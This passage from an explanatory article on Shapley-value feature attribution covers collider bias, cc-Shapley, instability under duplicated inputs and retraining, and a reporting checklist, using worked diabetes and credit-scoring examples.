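Carbohydrates get 0 points if they come first and −41 if glucose comes first, so their conditional SHAP value is about −20 points. Glucose gets +46 if it comes first and +6 if it comes second, for an average of +26. The marginal SHAP value for carbohydrates is also negative, roughly −28 points, because entering a bigger breakfast without changing the glucose value lowers the model's prediction.

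Eating a bigger breakfast would not change the prediction or the disease. Each extra unit of carbohydrate raises the glucose reading by 0.4, and the formula subtracts the same 0.4.

A variable with two causes, like glucose here, is called a collider. Once its value is known, a correlation appears between its causes, which is called collider bias. This bias affects every ordering in which glucose comes before carbohydrates.

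Carbohydrates are also a suppressor, an input that helps prediction by removing noise from another input. Among patients without diabetes, glucose readings have a variance of 200, half of which comes from breakfast, and subtracting 0.4 × C removes that half. Dropping carbohydrates because they have nothing to do with diabetes would therefore make the model's predictions worse.

Collider bias can also reverse the sign of a real cause's SHAP value. In a second invented example, a body mass index (BMI) of 35 instead of 25 raises the risk of diabetes from 12% to 27%. The model predicts diabetes from BMI, blood glucose and average blood sugar. Both BMI and diabetes raise the two sugar measurements. Among people with the same sugar measurements, those with a high BMI are therefore less likely to have diabetes, because their BMI partly explains the measurements. In Martin and Haufe's results, a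 high BMI generally gets negative SHAP values, and a reader could wrongly conclude that it protects against diabetes.

### Setting the context

Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley, treats the input being credited differently from the others. (The letters "cc" stand for "causal context".) The analyst observes the input being credited but sets the other known inputs by intervention. The contribution of input Xⱼ to a coalition S is

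E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and the usual Shapley weights average these contributions over all coalitions without Xⱼ.

If you set a patient's glucose level from outside, neither diabetes nor breakfast would affect it. You would then learn nothing about diabetes from what the patient ate, so carbohydrates get 0 in both orderings. Setting the breakfast is the same as observing it, because nothing in the example causes it, so glucose still gets +26 points.

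These credits sum to 26, although the prediction is 6 points above the baseline. The method does not satisfy efficiency because it has no single value function. The expected outcome for a coalition depends on which of its members the analyst observes and which they set.

Setting every input, as causal Shapley values do, would give each one zero credit if the aim is to explain the disease itself, because neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes. The result would be correct as a list of causes but useless for explaining how a doctor can detect the disease.

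Martin and Haufe prove that an input gets a cc-Shapley value of zero if the causal graph has no open path from that input to the outcome. A path is open if it can carry an association, and a path through a collider is closed unless the collider or one of its effects is known. Intervening on the context removes the arrows into the context, so the intervention can't open a closed path. The proof assumes that the graph is correct and includes every common cause.

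A non-zero value still doesn't identify a cause, as the credit for glucose shows. An input can also get credit because another variable in the graph causes both it and the outcome. If a model predicted lung cancer from smoking and tobacco-stained fingers, the stains would get credit in the ordering where they come first, even though they don't cause cancer.

Martin and Haufe tested cc-Shapley on real data, using measurements of eight proteins and a published graph of how they affect one another. The task was to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from the other seven. On its own, a high level of another protein, PKC, was a weak sign of high PKA. The ordinary Shapley values for PKC were mixed or even negative, while cc-Shapley kept the weak positive relationship. This fits the theory, but nobody knows the correct credits for these proteins. The cases came from a causal model that Martin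 and Haufe had fitted using the same graph, so the test can't show what happens when the graph is wrong.

Analysts usually have to get the graph from experts. Martin and Haufe instead estimated it with DirectLiNGAM in 3,000 simulated linear models with non-normal errors. The interventions still removed the distortion when the context was mainly a collider, but the simulations were designed to meet DirectLiNGAM's assumptions.

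### Large credit without causation

Collider bias is not the only reason that credit fails to identify causes. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, describe three independent causes A, B and C of an outcome T, and a fourth variable S that depends on the same causes:

T ← A + B + C + noise
S ← A + B + C + different noise

All the causes and noise terms have the same variance. Dividing R² by Shapley's rule, as LMG does, gives S 0.255 of the total of 0.75 and each real cause only 0.165.

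S has no effect on T, and it doesn't improve the prediction once A, B and C are known. It gets the largest share because it summarizes all three causes and so raises R² a lot when it comes early in an ordering. Dropping S would leave R² at 0.75, while dropping A would lower it to 0.625. The shares are therefore a poor guide to which inputs are causes and which a model can do without.

### Copies, retraining and stability

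An input's credit can also change when the case and its prediction stay the same. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one input changes the conditional values of all the inputs. If the bank with correlated incomes and debts adds a second income column, each income column gets 8.3 points and debt gets −6.7. Income as a whole falls from 20 points to 16.7, because at least one income column now comes before debt in two-thirds of the orderings. Two auditors who disagree about whether to count the copy will report different figures for the same model.

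Retraining can change the ranking of inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a short, computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. Suppose one model relies more on the first of two inputs, and an equally good model relies more on the second. The ranking must then change between the models, contradict one of them, or leave the two inputs tied.

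In gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, an input that the first tree happens to choose keeps an advantage over similar inputs in later trees. In Caraker and colleagues' idealized formula, that input gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as a similar one, where ρ is the correlation between them, so a correlation of 0.9 gives it about five times as much. In a random forest, the trees don't depend on one another, and the gap shrinks as more trees are added.

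They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the SHAP importances, which reduced reversals to below 1% but produces ties between inputs with identical roles. This is sensible for a researcher who wants to know which inputs tend to matter, but an applicant refused by one model still needs an explanation of that model.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) measures stability with a score of 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation after a small disturbance. The disturbances include noise in the inputs, redundant inputs, model updates and shifts in the data. In tests on brain recordings, movement sensors, electricity demand and images, Shapley-based methods were often unstable.

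An explanation that never changes would score a perfect 1, so a high score doesn't show that an explanation is right. If retraining makes a model rely on debt instead of income, a faithful explanation should change.

### Do SHAP values help people?

Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP output represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. In 2019, Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. In an earlier study of a company's data science team, managers declared a model useful because the inputs it ranked highly matched their expectations.

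These findings are compatible with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's experiment, in which explanations helped people understand a model, because understanding what a model does is a different task from noticing when it is wrong.

### What to report with a SHAP value

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use SHAP or similar methods. It covers the model and its output, what counts as an input, the baseline, the value function, the sampling method, the axioms satisfied, the approximation error, two kinds of test, and known weaknesses. One test is to scramble the model's learned weights and check that the credits change, since credits that stay the same can't be describing what the model learned.

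The scale of the output matters because many classifiers are explained in log odds instead of probabilities. Adding 1 to the log odds raises a probability from 12% to 27%, but from 0.1% to only about 0.3%.

The background data matter just as much. If the bank compares its applicant with approved borrowers, whose average income might be 65, the marginal credit for an income of 70 falls from +40 to +10. Both figures are correct, but they compare the applicant with different groups.

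For the applicant with correlated income and debt, a short report could look like this:

| What to state | The bank's report |
|---|---|
| Output and credits | Credit score in points: income +20, debt −10 |
| Value function | Conditional, assuming normally distributed inputs |
| Background data | 100 past applicants, including those refused |
| Error from sampling orderings | None, because the bank used both orderings |
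| Error from estimating the correlation | About 3 points for each credit |
| Credits by ordering | Income +10 or +30, debt 0 or −20 |
| Causal assumptions | None, so the credits are not effects of changing income or debt |

The checklist has no separate item for causal assumptions, but it should, because readers are likely to assume a causal meaning unless the report rules it out. If the bank wants to make a causal claim, it should use a method based on a causal graph and state which graph it assumed.
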